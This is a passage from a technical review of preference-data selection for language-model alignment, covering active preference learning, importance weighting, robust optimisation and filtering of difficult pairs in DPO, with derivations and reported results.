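where the constant $C$ makes the numbers add up to the budget. As the noise increases, $m_k$ grows with the square of $s_k$ and eventually exceeds the other term. A rare kind with moderately noisy labels may therefore deserve extra ones, while a kind made up of low-quality prompts deserves none.

Extra labels also don't correct errors that annotators share. If most annotators prefer a confident answer based on last year's visa rules, a thousand more labels will still favor that answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a starting set barely improved the reward model, whereas adding curated pairs kept improving it. Shared errors would explain this, but so would a large number of added pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

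### Active Preference Optimization

The formulas above fix the split in advance. In active learning, an algorithm instead uses the labels collected so far to choose the next prompt. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proposed such an algorithm, APO, and proved that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail.

They assume that the true reward is linear, $r^*(x,a) = \phi(x,a)^\top\theta^*$. Here $\phi(x,a)$ is a known list of $d$ features of prompt $x$ and response $a$, such as the output of a language model's second-to-last layer, and $\theta^*$ holds the unknown weights. The features and weights are bounded, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

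The proof uses a pool of $N$ prompts, each with two responses described by two features. The same response is better on every prompt, by the same reward gap. On $N-1$ ordinary prompts, the two responses differ only in the first feature. On one odd prompt, they differ mostly in the second feature, and the better response has the lower value of the first. The developer labels $T$ prompts drawn at random, with $T$ much smaller than $N$. The draw probably misses the odd prompt, and the reward gap is large enough that the labels are probably all correct. Both happen with probability at least $1-2T/N$, which is 98% for 1,000 labels and 100,000 prompts. The fitted reward model then relies on the first feature alone and ranks the worse response higher on the odd prompt.

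How bad this is depends on the measure of error. Das and colleagues define the error of the learned policy $\pi_T$ as

$$R(T) = \max_{x}\,\max_{a}\,\big[r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,\pi_T(x))\big]$$

The outer maximum runs over prompts, so $R(T)$ is the loss on the worst prompt in the pool. With 100,000 prompts, the policy loses about 11.5 in reward on the odd prompt and nothing on the other 99,999, so the average loss over the pool is about 0.0001. The proof shows that random selection can fail badly on one prompt, but not that it wastes the budget for the average user. The average loss would be large only if the odd prompt were much more common in deployment than in the pool. Importance weights couldn't fix that, because a prompt missing from the labelled data has no training loss to rescale.

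APO avoids the failure by measuring how uncertain the reward model is about each pair. For responses $a$ and $a'$ with feature difference $z = \phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a')$, the uncertainty is

$$b(x,a,a') = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_s w_s\, z_s z_s^\top$$

The sum runs over the pairs labelled so far. The weight $w_s$ is the slope of the logistic function at the estimated reward gap, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Uncertainty is high when the two responses in the new pair differ in a way that few labelled pairs do. In each round, APO finds the most uncertain pair for every prompt, gets a label for the most uncertain of these, and refits the reward model. In the counterexample, it would reach the odd prompt by the second round, since no ordinary prompt has responses that differ in the second feature.

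Das and colleagues prove that APO's error on the worst prompt is at most roughly proportional to $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic function on any possible pair. If the largest reward gap is 3, $\kappa$ is about 22, but for a gap of 10 it is about 22,000. In their counterexample, $\kappa$ is at least about as large as the number of prompts, so the bound is weak when there are fewer labels than prompts. The bound also holds for the average error, which can't be larger than the worst, but it doesn't show that APO beats random selection on average.

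The experiments do measure averages. In one, Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the preferences. A reward model trained on the 5% of the 5,000 pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In the other, they used the small model gemma-2b and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. APO's policy beat the random-selection policy by 60 to 40 in both experiments. The second experiment favoured active selection, because Das and colleagues had built the pool so that 56% of its pairs had nearly tied responses, one measure of difficulty, up from about 43% in the source data. In neither experiment did they measure how often users send each kind of prompt or report the error on the worst kind.

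### Selecting for the average user

APO's rule doesn't use deployment frequency. If the kinds of prompt share no features and have similar slopes, the most uncertain kind is the one with the fewest labels, so APO splits the labels almost equally. In the 95% and 5% illustration, this split gives an average error 39% above the minimum.

Statisticians have long distinguished these two aims. As *Extensions of the regret-minimization algorithm for optimal design* (2025) sets out for linear regression, a G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction error and a V-optimal design the average one. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) defines V-optimality for any chosen set of target points. For prompts, the natural targets would be a sample from the deployment distribution. With $x_i$ for the features of an example and $S$ for the selected examples,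 the design minimises

$$\operatorname{tr}\Big(\big(\lambda I + \sum_{i\in S} x_i x_i^\top\big)^{-1} L\Big)$$

where $L$ is the average of $\bar{x}\bar{x}^\top$ over the target points $\bar{x}$. If each kind has a single feature of its own, this expression reduces to $\sum_k p_k/(\lambda+n_k)$, and for small $\lambda$ the best split is the square-root rule. If kinds share features, the same expression accounts for the transfer between them. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so in practice developers would need an approximation. Preference labels also add the logistic slopes, which depend on the rewards the developer is trying to learn.

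Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise APO on other grounds. They point out that the size of a reward gap can be very uncertain even when it is clear which response is better. If the plausible gaps run from 1 to 5, another label is largely wasted, but if they run from −0.5 to 0.5, either response could be better. Their algorithm picks the pair with the largest value of $D - |\hat\Delta|$, where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated gap and $D$ is half the width of its confidence interval. In their example, all but one of $d$ unrelated pairs have a gap of 1, and the last has a tiny gap $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, APO's rule needs $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to rank every pair correctly, and theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, APO's rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200.

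On Anthropic's comparisons, Zhao and Jun's method ranked held-out pairs more accurately than random selection, APO and three other rules. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen model. When they used the resulting reward models to pick the best of eight responses, two larger reward models preferred the method's choices on average, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. However, their criterion can use half of those 200 labels on a pair whose two responses are almost equally good, where a wrong choice barely affects the user. It also counts every pair equally, regardless of how often users send the prompt.

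*Reviving The Classics* (2025) chooses the comparisons that add the most Fisher information, a standard measure of how much a dataset reveals about unknown parameters. This is a compromise between favouring responses that differ in new ways and avoiding comparisons whose outcome is obvious.

When developers train the policy with reinforcement learning, they must decide how many prompts to use and how many responses to sample for each, since labels aren't the constraint. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives bounds that strongly favour using more prompts over sampling more responses per prompt if a new prompt takes the same compute as another response. In practice a new prompt often takes more, because the model has to process its text first. If the compute for a new prompt relative to another response rises eightfold, the best number of responses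 per prompt rises fourfold.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) selects prompts for DPO using both the entropy of the policy, which is high when its responses to a prompt vary widely, and how certain the policy is about which response is better. The paper reports faster learning and a better final model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, generating new responses throughout training. The rule was no better than random selection in most settings, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

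The exception was Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse. When it was trained for harmlessness, random selection lowered its scores on general benchmarks by about 10 points on average, with very large variation between runs, while active selection kept them steady. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and didn't control for the topic or difficulty of their prompts. Everyday requests for a story also have high entropy, so a high-entropy prompt isn't necessarily rare.

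## Weighting the data to correct for prompt shift

If a developer's preference pairs cover the right kinds of prompt in the wrong proportions, the developer can correct for this without paying for new labels. Importance weighting rescales the loss on each pair, giving more weight to kinds of prompt that are rarer in training than in deployment and less to those that are over-represented. This requires an estimate of the deployment distribution. Robust methods don't need that estimate, because they minimize the loss on the worst-case distribution within a set distance of the training data.

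### Importance weights and effective sample size

To apply importance weighting, the developer estimates how often each kind of prompt occurs in deployment and divides that frequency by the kind's frequency in the training data. The result is the importance weight. The developer then multiplies the loss on each pair by the weight for its prompt and trains as usual. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 20% of prompts in deployment but 5% of the training pairs. Its weight is 4, and the weight for all other prompts is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

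Write $p(x)$ for the deployment frequency of prompt $x$, $q(x)$ for its training frequency and $\ell(x)$ for the average loss on its pairs. Then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)$$

The left side is the average weighted loss over the training data, and the right side is the average loss in deployment. This version assumes that only the prompts have shifted. If users in deployment also prefer different answers, the two frequencies must be for the whole example, including its responses and label.

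The cost is precision, because a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate the average. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of pair $i$. It estimates how many unweighted pairs from deployment would give an equally precise average. Segovia-Martín et al. (2025), in *A Unified View of Double-Weighting for Marginal Distribution Shift*, use it to compare weighting methods. The table applies the formula to 10,000 training pairs and a kind of prompt that makes up 20% of deployment.

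| Share of training | Pairs of this kind | Weight | Weight of other pairs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 500 | 4 | 0.84 | about 6,800 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | about 1,160 |
| 0% | 0 | none exists | – | – |

When rare prompts make up 0.5% of the data, their 50 pairs carry a fifth of the total weight. One mislabelled pair among them has as much influence as about 50 mislabelled pairs from other kinds of prompts.

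The effective sample size describes the average over all prompts. For the rare kind alone, the developer still has only 500 or 50 pairs, because weighting adds no information about which answers people prefer. New labels do add that information, so the best split of a labelling budget can give a rare kind of prompt more than its deployment share. Weights below 1 on that kind can then restore the deployment proportions in the loss.

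If this kind of prompt is missing from training altogether, weighting can't make up for it, because there are no pairs to weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, give the formal condition that anything with zero probability in training must also have zero probability in deployment. If that condition fails here, the weighted loss leaves out a fifth of what users ask, however accurate the other weights are.

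Developers can also limit large weights and accept some bias in return. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes flattening, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weight of 40 becomes 6.3 and the effective sample size recovers to about 8,500. But the rare kind then supplies only 3.4% of the weighted loss, when it should supply 20%. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead uses the relative density ratio,

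$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha\,p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(x)}$$

which can't exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight of 40 becomes 8.2, and the rare kind supplies 4.8% of the loss. Both remedies take back most of the correction where the shift is largest.

### Estimating the weights

If the developer can sort prompts into kinds and count them, the weight for each kind is its share of deployment prompts divided by its share of training prompts. Practical guidance was about half as common in the Australian WildChat conversations as in ChatGPT messages worldwide, so a developer who trained on the WildChat conversations and deployed to ChatGPT's users would give those prompts a weight of about 2. Requests for the model to produce something were nearly twice as common in the WildChat conversations and would get a weight of about 0.53.

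*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026), which deals with maps rather than language, recommends matching a few such summaries because direct estimates of the density ratio are often unstable when each example has many features. The resulting weights are coarse, so a visa question would get the same weight as every other request for information, even if visa questions were much rarer in training than the others.

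A finer method trains a classifier to distinguish deployment prompts from training prompts. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) computes the weight, up to a constant factor, as $g/(1-g)$, where $g$ is the classifier's probability that an example comes from the target distribution, here the deployment prompts. With equal numbers of prompts from each source, a prompt with $g = 0.8$ gets a weight of 4. The largest weights are the hardest to estimate because they change the most with small errors in $g$. For example, a weight of 40 corresponds to $g = 0.976$, and an error of one percentage point in $g$ would change the weight to about 28 or 68.

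*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) adds that its authors know of no unbiased estimator of the weights, although the weighted loss can still converge to the right value as the data grow.

### Weights in large networks

The weight given to a kind of prompt, like its share of the training data, matters less when the model is large enough to fit every pair. In DPO, a pair with weight $w$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $w\,\sigma(-\text{gap})$. For large gaps, $\sigma(-\text{gap})$ is close to $e^{-\text{gap}}$, so multiplying a pair's loss by 40 has about the same effect on its gradient as lowering its gap by $\log 40$, or about 3.7. A network that can memorise the whole dataset keeps widening every gap. Once the gaps reach 20, an extra 3.7 on the rare prompts hardly changes what the policy does. Preference training usually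 stops after a few passes over the data, before the gaps become this wide, so the weights should still have some effect.

Fang and colleagues address a different problem, how to estimate the weights. An example's weight depends on the same complex input as the prediction, so estimating it may be no easier than the task itself. Older estimators work on simple data but can't use deep networks well. A trained network could turn each input into a short list of features from which to estimate the weights, but training the network properly already requires those weights.

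Fang and colleagues first tried training the network without weights and using its features to compute fixed ones. This was only slightly better than using no features, because the unweighted network was itself biased towards the training data. Their solution, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between the two tasks. It requires a small validation set drawn from deployment. Every weight starts at 1, and the network trains for a few epochs (passes over the data). From then on, each training step has three parts:

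1. The network processes a small batch of training examples and a small batch of validation examples.
2. An estimator chooses weights that make the training batch resemble the validation batch, either in the network's internal features or in its losses.
3. The network's parameters move to reduce the weighted training loss, with the weights held fixed.

The estimator keeps each weight between zero and an upper limit, and the average weight close to 1. When it matches losses, the weights only have to make the weighted training loss agree with the validation loss for the current network. This is easier than matching the true density ratio and may have many solutions. In experiments with classifiers on three datasets, the method did well against the alternatives of the time. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) identifies slow computation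 and support for too few estimators as the method's remaining limits.

This helps with estimation but doesn't solve the problem of memorisation. If the network has memorised its training examples, all their losses are near zero, so no weights with an average of 1 and a modest upper limit can make the weighted training loss match a substantial validation loss.

### IW-DPO

*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift* applies the same idea to preference pairs. Lodkaew, Fang, Ishida and Sugiyama call their method IW-DPO. They treat each example as a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $b$ that is 1 or −1 depending on which response the annotator preferred. Its probability is a product of three factors:

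$$p(x)\;p(y_1,y_2 \mid x)\;p(b \mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

Any of the three factors can change between training and deployment. IW-DPO estimates one weight for the whole example, so the developer doesn't have to know which factor changed.

Each training step uses the current policy to reduce every example to one or two numbers. The IW-DPO-L version uses the DPO loss, and IW-DPO-R uses the two rewards that the policy implies, $\beta\log\rho(y_1)$ and $\beta\log\rho(y_2)$. A density-ratio estimator compares these numbers between the training data and a much smaller validation set from deployment. It gives high weights to training examples whose numbers are relatively more common in the validation set than in the training data. The step then updates the policy using the weighted DPO loss.

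IW-DPO-R can give different weights to two pairs that have the same loss, while IW-DPO-L must weight them equally. For example, the policy might rank both pairs correctly by the same gap, but make both responses in one pair more likely than the reference model does and both responses in the other less likely. Lodkaew and colleagues found that differences between weights were clearer when the weights were based on rewards.

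They tested three shifts:

| Training data | Test data | What shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful responses, some harmful and some harmless | Helpful and harmless responses | Responses or labels |
| Preference labels from American and Indian culture | Labels from Indian culture | Labels |
| Science-fiction and science prompts | Science prompts | Prompts, possibly with labels |

The overall win rate was about 4% higher than with standard DPO. The gains were larger for harmlessness and science than for culture. Performance fell as the shift became more severe. The choice of density-ratio estimator made little difference.

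The science scenario is evidence that weighting can help with prompt shift, but it is an easy case because the deployment data contains only part of the training data's content. The ideal weights therefore remove the science-fiction pairs and keep the rest. If science supplied half of 10,000 pairs, its ideal weight would be 2 and the effective sample size would be 5,000. If it supplied 5%, the effective sample size would be 500, which would help explain the losses under severe shift. The experiments don't test a deployment mix in which common prompts remain and a rare kind becomes more frequent.

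Small validation sets also contain little information about rare prompts. If one request in 3,000 concerns Australian visas, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 72% chance of containing none. The estimator can still raise the weight of visa pairs if their losses or rewards happen to resemble those of other validation examples, but it can also give them a low weight for reasons equally unrelated to visas.

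### Training for the worst nearby distribution

A developer who doesn't know the deployment distribution can choose a set of plausible ones and train for the worst of them, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply it to reward models, PPO and DPO. For a reward model $r$, the objective is

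$$\min_r\;\max_{\mathcal{D}'\,:\,d(\mathcal{D}',\mathcal{D})\le\rho}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}'} \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

$\rho$ is a distance limit, unrelated to the likelihood ratio $\rho(y)$ in DPO. The distance $d$ is total variation, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If $\rho$ is 0, this is ordinary training. In the example with 10,000 pairs, moving from 5% to 20% is a distance of 0.15, moving from 0.5% to 20% is 0.195, and moving from zero to 20% is 0.20. The last two distances are nearly equal, but weighting can address the shift from 0.5% and not the shift from zero.

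The algorithm draws a small batch of $n$ pairs, computes their losses and finds the weights within distance $\rho$ of uniform that make the weighted loss largest. It then updates the reward model with those weights and repeats. When the distance is total variation, the algorithm takes weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives it all to the pair with the highest. In a batch of 100 with $\rho = 0.2$, the 20 lowest-loss pairs get no weight, and the highest-loss pair gets 21% of the weight, up from 1%.

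The algorithm gives a rare kind of prompt extra weight only if the pairs with that kind of prompt have high losses, and it can't give any weight to a kind that the training data lacks. It also reweights whole pairs, including their responses and labels, even though Mandal and colleagues mainly want to protect against changes in prompts.

For reward models that are linear in fixed features, Mandal and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case loss in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, with batches of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about 16 times as many pairs in total. The batches must be large because the worst-case loss on a small batch is a biased estimate of the worst-case loss on the whole dataset.

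The PPO version gives extra weight to prompts where the policy's reward, minus the penalty for diverging from the reference model, is lowest. But rewards may not be comparable across prompts. Preference labels depend only on the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could score every answer to one prompt low without contradicting any label. The prompts that get extra weight are therefore not necessarily the ones the policy answers worst.

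In the main experiments, Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset, and tested it on other datasets. They used 400,000 examples for reward models and DPO. The table gives the scores.

| Distance limit | Reward model on RewardBench | DPO on Unified-Feedback | DPO on HHH Alignment | DPO on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
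| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

For reward models, the best average gain was 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors. The reasoning score rose more, from 66.8 to 71.4, while the score on hard chat prompts fell from 45.0 to 42.5. In a breakdown of a single run, one of seven reasoning subsets rose by 14 points and none of the others by more than 5. Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why robust training helps reasoning. In the PPO experiments, which used only 5,000 training examples, most differences were around a point or less.

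DPO gained more, by up to 3.3 points on MT-Bench. But it also improved on Unified-Feedback, the dataset it trained on, and improved most at a distance limit of 1.0, where protecting against other distributions should hurt performance on the training distribution most. Part of the gain may come from concentrating on pairs the policy had not yet learned. The test datasets also differ from the training data in responses and labels as well as prompts, so the results don't isolate the effect of prompt shift.

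The best limit was 0.2 for reward models, 0.4 for DPO on MT-Bench and 0.8 for DPO on HHH Alignment. A developer without deployment data would have to choose a limit some other way.

### High losses and wrong labels

The main objection to this approach is that a pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because the model cannot answer the prompt well. In a batch of 100 pairs, for example, the policy might rank 99 as the annotators did, by a gap of 3, and rank one mislabelled pair opposite to its label, also by 3. The mislabelled pair would then supply 17% of the sum of the factors that scale the gradient in ordinary DPO, and 84% with a distance limit of 0.2.

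Mandal and colleagues' main defence is to keep the limit small, and they discuss methods for handling flipped labels only as related work. They attribute the reward models' collapse at limits above 0.2 to the wide range of shifts the models must withstand, but amplified label errors could also explain it. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations because they don't vary the number of wrong labels, but a limit of 0.2 already lets a single pair dominate a batch.

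Importance weighting is less prone to this problem if the validation labels are accurate, because mislabelled training pairs with very high losses will have few counterparts in the validation set and get low weights. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses classifiers to estimate how closely each training example matches the responses people prefer, and applies the robust objective only to the relevant part of the data. However, it addresses shift that comes from responses written by language models, not from prompts.

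Kim and colleagues go further and remove prompts from the worst case. Their method, DPO-PRO, takes the observed prompts and responses as reliable and allows only the preference probabilities to vary. Let $\hat{P}$ be the estimated probability that annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, such as the share of several annotators who chose it. DPO-PRO trains on the value of $P$ that gives the largest loss subject to

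$$(P-\hat{P})^2 \le \rho\,\hat{P}(1-\hat{P})$$

If the policy already favours $y_1$, this value is $\hat{P} - \sqrt{\rho\hat{P}(1-\hat{P})}$, or zero if that is negative. With this formula, the method takes little more compute than standard DPO and is equivalent to adding a penalty for wide reward gaps on pairs where annotators disagree. For example, with $\rho = 0.04$, the reward gap with the lowest loss shrinks from 0.41 to about 0.01 if 60% of annotators prefer $y_1$, but only from 2.94 to 2.27 if 95% do.

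DPO-PRO thus reduces the influence of ambiguous pairs on training, whereas optimizing for the worst case over the whole dataset may increase it. But if each pair has only one yes-or-no label, $\hat{P}$ is 0 or 1, the permitted deviation is zero, and the method reduces to standard DPO. A wrong label then has the same effect as in standard DPO, unless the developer softens all labels in advance, for instance by replacing 1 with 0.9.

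Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on Phi-3-mini with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They treated a reward model's preferences as the truth and reversed some of them during training. If the true probability that one response is preferred is 0.9 and 20% of preferences are reversed, the policy trains on a probability of 0.74. They report that DPO-PRO withstood this noise better than standard DPO and earlier robust versions. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a policy on HelpSteer2 prompts with labels from one reward model, evaluates it on other reward objectives, and reports that standard DPO deteriorates under this change in preferences. Neither experiment tests a change in the mix of prompts.

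Kim and colleagues leave prompts out, arguing that developers control how they collect prompts and that uncertainty about prompts shrinks as the data grow, whereas disagreement between annotators persists. This argument is reasonable if the new prompts come from deployment, but if they come from contractors or an old log, collecting more only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

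## Evidence that leaving out difficult prompts helps

Robust training gives extra weight to the pairs with the highest losses. Several studies from 2025 instead removed those pairs, or the prompts that a model answered worst, and the resulting models often scored higher on the usual benchmarks than models trained on all the data. The studies measured difficulty in different ways, and some of the data they removed had wrong labels or meaningless prompts.

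### The weight of a pair in a DPO update

The gradient of the DPO loss suggests why difficult pairs might do harm. Let $\rho(y)$ again be the likelihood ratio from the DPO loss, which compares the policy with the reference model. For one pair, write $u$ for the reward gap that the policy implies:

$$u = \beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)\big]$$

The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$. Since the slope of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, the slope of the loss with respect to $u$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$, which equals $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model stays fixed, so only the policy's own probabilities contribute to the gradient of $u$. The chain rule then gives

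$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed expression is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Since $\beta$ is the same for every pair, only $\sigma(-u)$ depends on how well the policy already ranks the pair.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every gap is 0 and every pair has the same weight. Suppose the policy then learns to rank 90 of 100 pairs correctly by a gap of 3 but can't learn the other ten, whose gaps stay at 0. Those ten pairs supply 54% of the total weight, or 63% if the policy ranks them wrongly by a gap of 1. If the policy can't learn the real reason for these labels, the updates may teach it something else that lowers the loss, such as to write longer answers.

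The imbalance is much smaller if the gaps stay small. Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and counted a pair as learned once its gap stayed above 0.4. If the 90 learned pairs have gaps of 0.4, the ten difficult pairs account for only 12% of the weight. Difficult pairs therefore dominate only after the other gaps have grown well beyond 0.4. The effect of the difficult pairs also depends on the directions in the brackets, which partly cancel if those pairs have nothing in common.

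### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues built a training method, Selective DPO, on their measure of difficulty, a pair's loss under copies of the model trained on other pairs:

1. Split the preference data at random into two halves and train a copy of the model with DPO on each half. Repeat this with two more random splits, which makes six copies in all.
2. Compute each pair's loss under the three copies that didn't train on it, and take the average.
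3. Keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train the original model on them with DPO, from easy to difficult.

The six copies take as much training as three passes over the full data.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a pair's difficulty is stable by training four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each on different samples. The runs learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. For each model, the rank correlation between when it learned a pair and the pair's average loss was 0.92 or 0.93. This shows the measure is reliable, but a wrongly labelled pair would also be learned late in every run.

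They then compared training on all the pairs with training on the easier ones, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets. They used a reward model to judge the answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them in order, so most of the benefit came from leaving difficult pairs out.

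The table gives scores on the standard benchmarks for models trained on UltraFeedback. WPO, a variant of DPO that reweights pairs, was the strongest competitor.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
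| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | WPO | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 9–16% is the difference in raw win rate, which is 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama. The gains fall to 12.0 and 6.7 points after adjustment for length, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses. They also took the plain DPO scores from an earlier paper, so differences in training set-up may account for part of the gain. They chose to keep half the data after seeing results on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, which favours their method on that benchmark. This last objection applies less to the Arena-Hard gains of 6.6 and 8.2 points.

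Selective DPO did worse than plain DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with all four models. The drop was about 1 point for Gemma-2-9B, 2 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 6 for Llama-3-8B, but Mistral-7B's score fell from 30.4 to 14.5. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to two things: many mathematics problems are among the difficult pairs, and the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6. A change in the cut-off that hardly affects the score on a general benchmark can therefore have a large effect on one kind of prompt.

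### Wrong labels or limited capacity

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. To test whether wrong labels were responsible instead, they sorted a dataset of about 7,000 pairs by difficulty and reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.

This rules out most of the labels being wrong, but many still could be. If 30% of the labels on the difficult pairs are wrong, reversing every label leaves 70% wrong. Reversing a label also doesn't help when the two responses are equally good. In a more selective test on UltraFeedback, they reversed only the labels that a reward model classified as wrong. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1 to 15.4 for Mistral and from 18.2 to 19.1 for Llama, far less than with Selective DPO. This is better evidence against wrong labels as the explanation,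 although it relies on the reward model to find them.

The examples in the paper's appendix count against the capacity explanation. In one of the three pairs with the highest loss, the task is to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. Both responses punctuate it, but the chosen one adds a long description of the route. In another pair, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from a text about World Cup tickets, with three possible answers. The rejected response is "Yes." and the chosen one is a gushing, childlike paragraph about passports. These are simple prompts with labels that are probably wrong, as Gao and colleagues say.

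The rejected responses in the three easiest pairs share a childlike style, full of giggles and bounces. A copy of the model that learned from such pairs to avoid this style would have a high loss on the World Cup pair. A high validation loss can therefore mean that a label contradicts the rest of the data, even if the prompt is simple.

The pairs around the 60% mark fit the capacity explanation better. One prompt is to add an eight-digit number and a fifteen-digit number, and another is to translate from Japanese into Filipino. Their labels are correct, but a 7-billion-parameter model may not be able to do the tasks. The translation prompt is also probably rare, and Selective DPO would discard it when it keeps the easiest half of the pairs.

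The model could also have forgotten what it learned from easy pairs when training moved on to difficult ones. To test this, Gao and colleagues filled part of every batch with randomly chosen pairs, so that the model kept seeing both kinds. It performed no better than with strict sorting. Raising or lowering the learning rate didn't prevent the drop in performance either. They ran these tests only on Mistral-7B with the smaller dataset.

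Their most direct evidence for the role of capacity comes from training three sizes of Qwen-2.5 ten times each on pairs sorted by difficulty. They fitted a parabola to the win rate over the course of training and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. The peak was at 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion.

Wrong labels alone wouldn't obviously produce this trend, because they are wrong for models of every size. However, each model ranked the pairs itself, and a larger model may be better at placing the mislabelled pairs last, so it could train on more of the correctly labelled pairs before reaching them. Training all three sizes in the same order, after people had checked the labels, would help to separate the explanations. In a related test, a 7-billion-parameter model gained somewhat less from the 3-billion-parameter model's ranking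 than from its own.

### Prompts whose answers score low

A pair's loss depends on both the prompt and its two responses. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the difficulty of the prompt alone. The model wrote ten responses to each of the 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model scored them, and prompts with low average scores counted as difficult. To build the training pairs, Xiao and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and took the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

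This removes human labelling errors but adds a dependence on the reward model, whose scores may not be comparable between prompts. To check for this, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 800 prompts, and it put over 85% of them in the same difficulty quarter as the reward model had. They also ranked the prompts with a second reward model trained on different data, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. Each reward model's hardest quarter contained roughly 15,000 prompts, and about 9,400 prompts were in both.

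They then trained each model on the hardest quarter of the prompts and, for comparison, on three random samples of the same size from the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the results for the three random samples averaged.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
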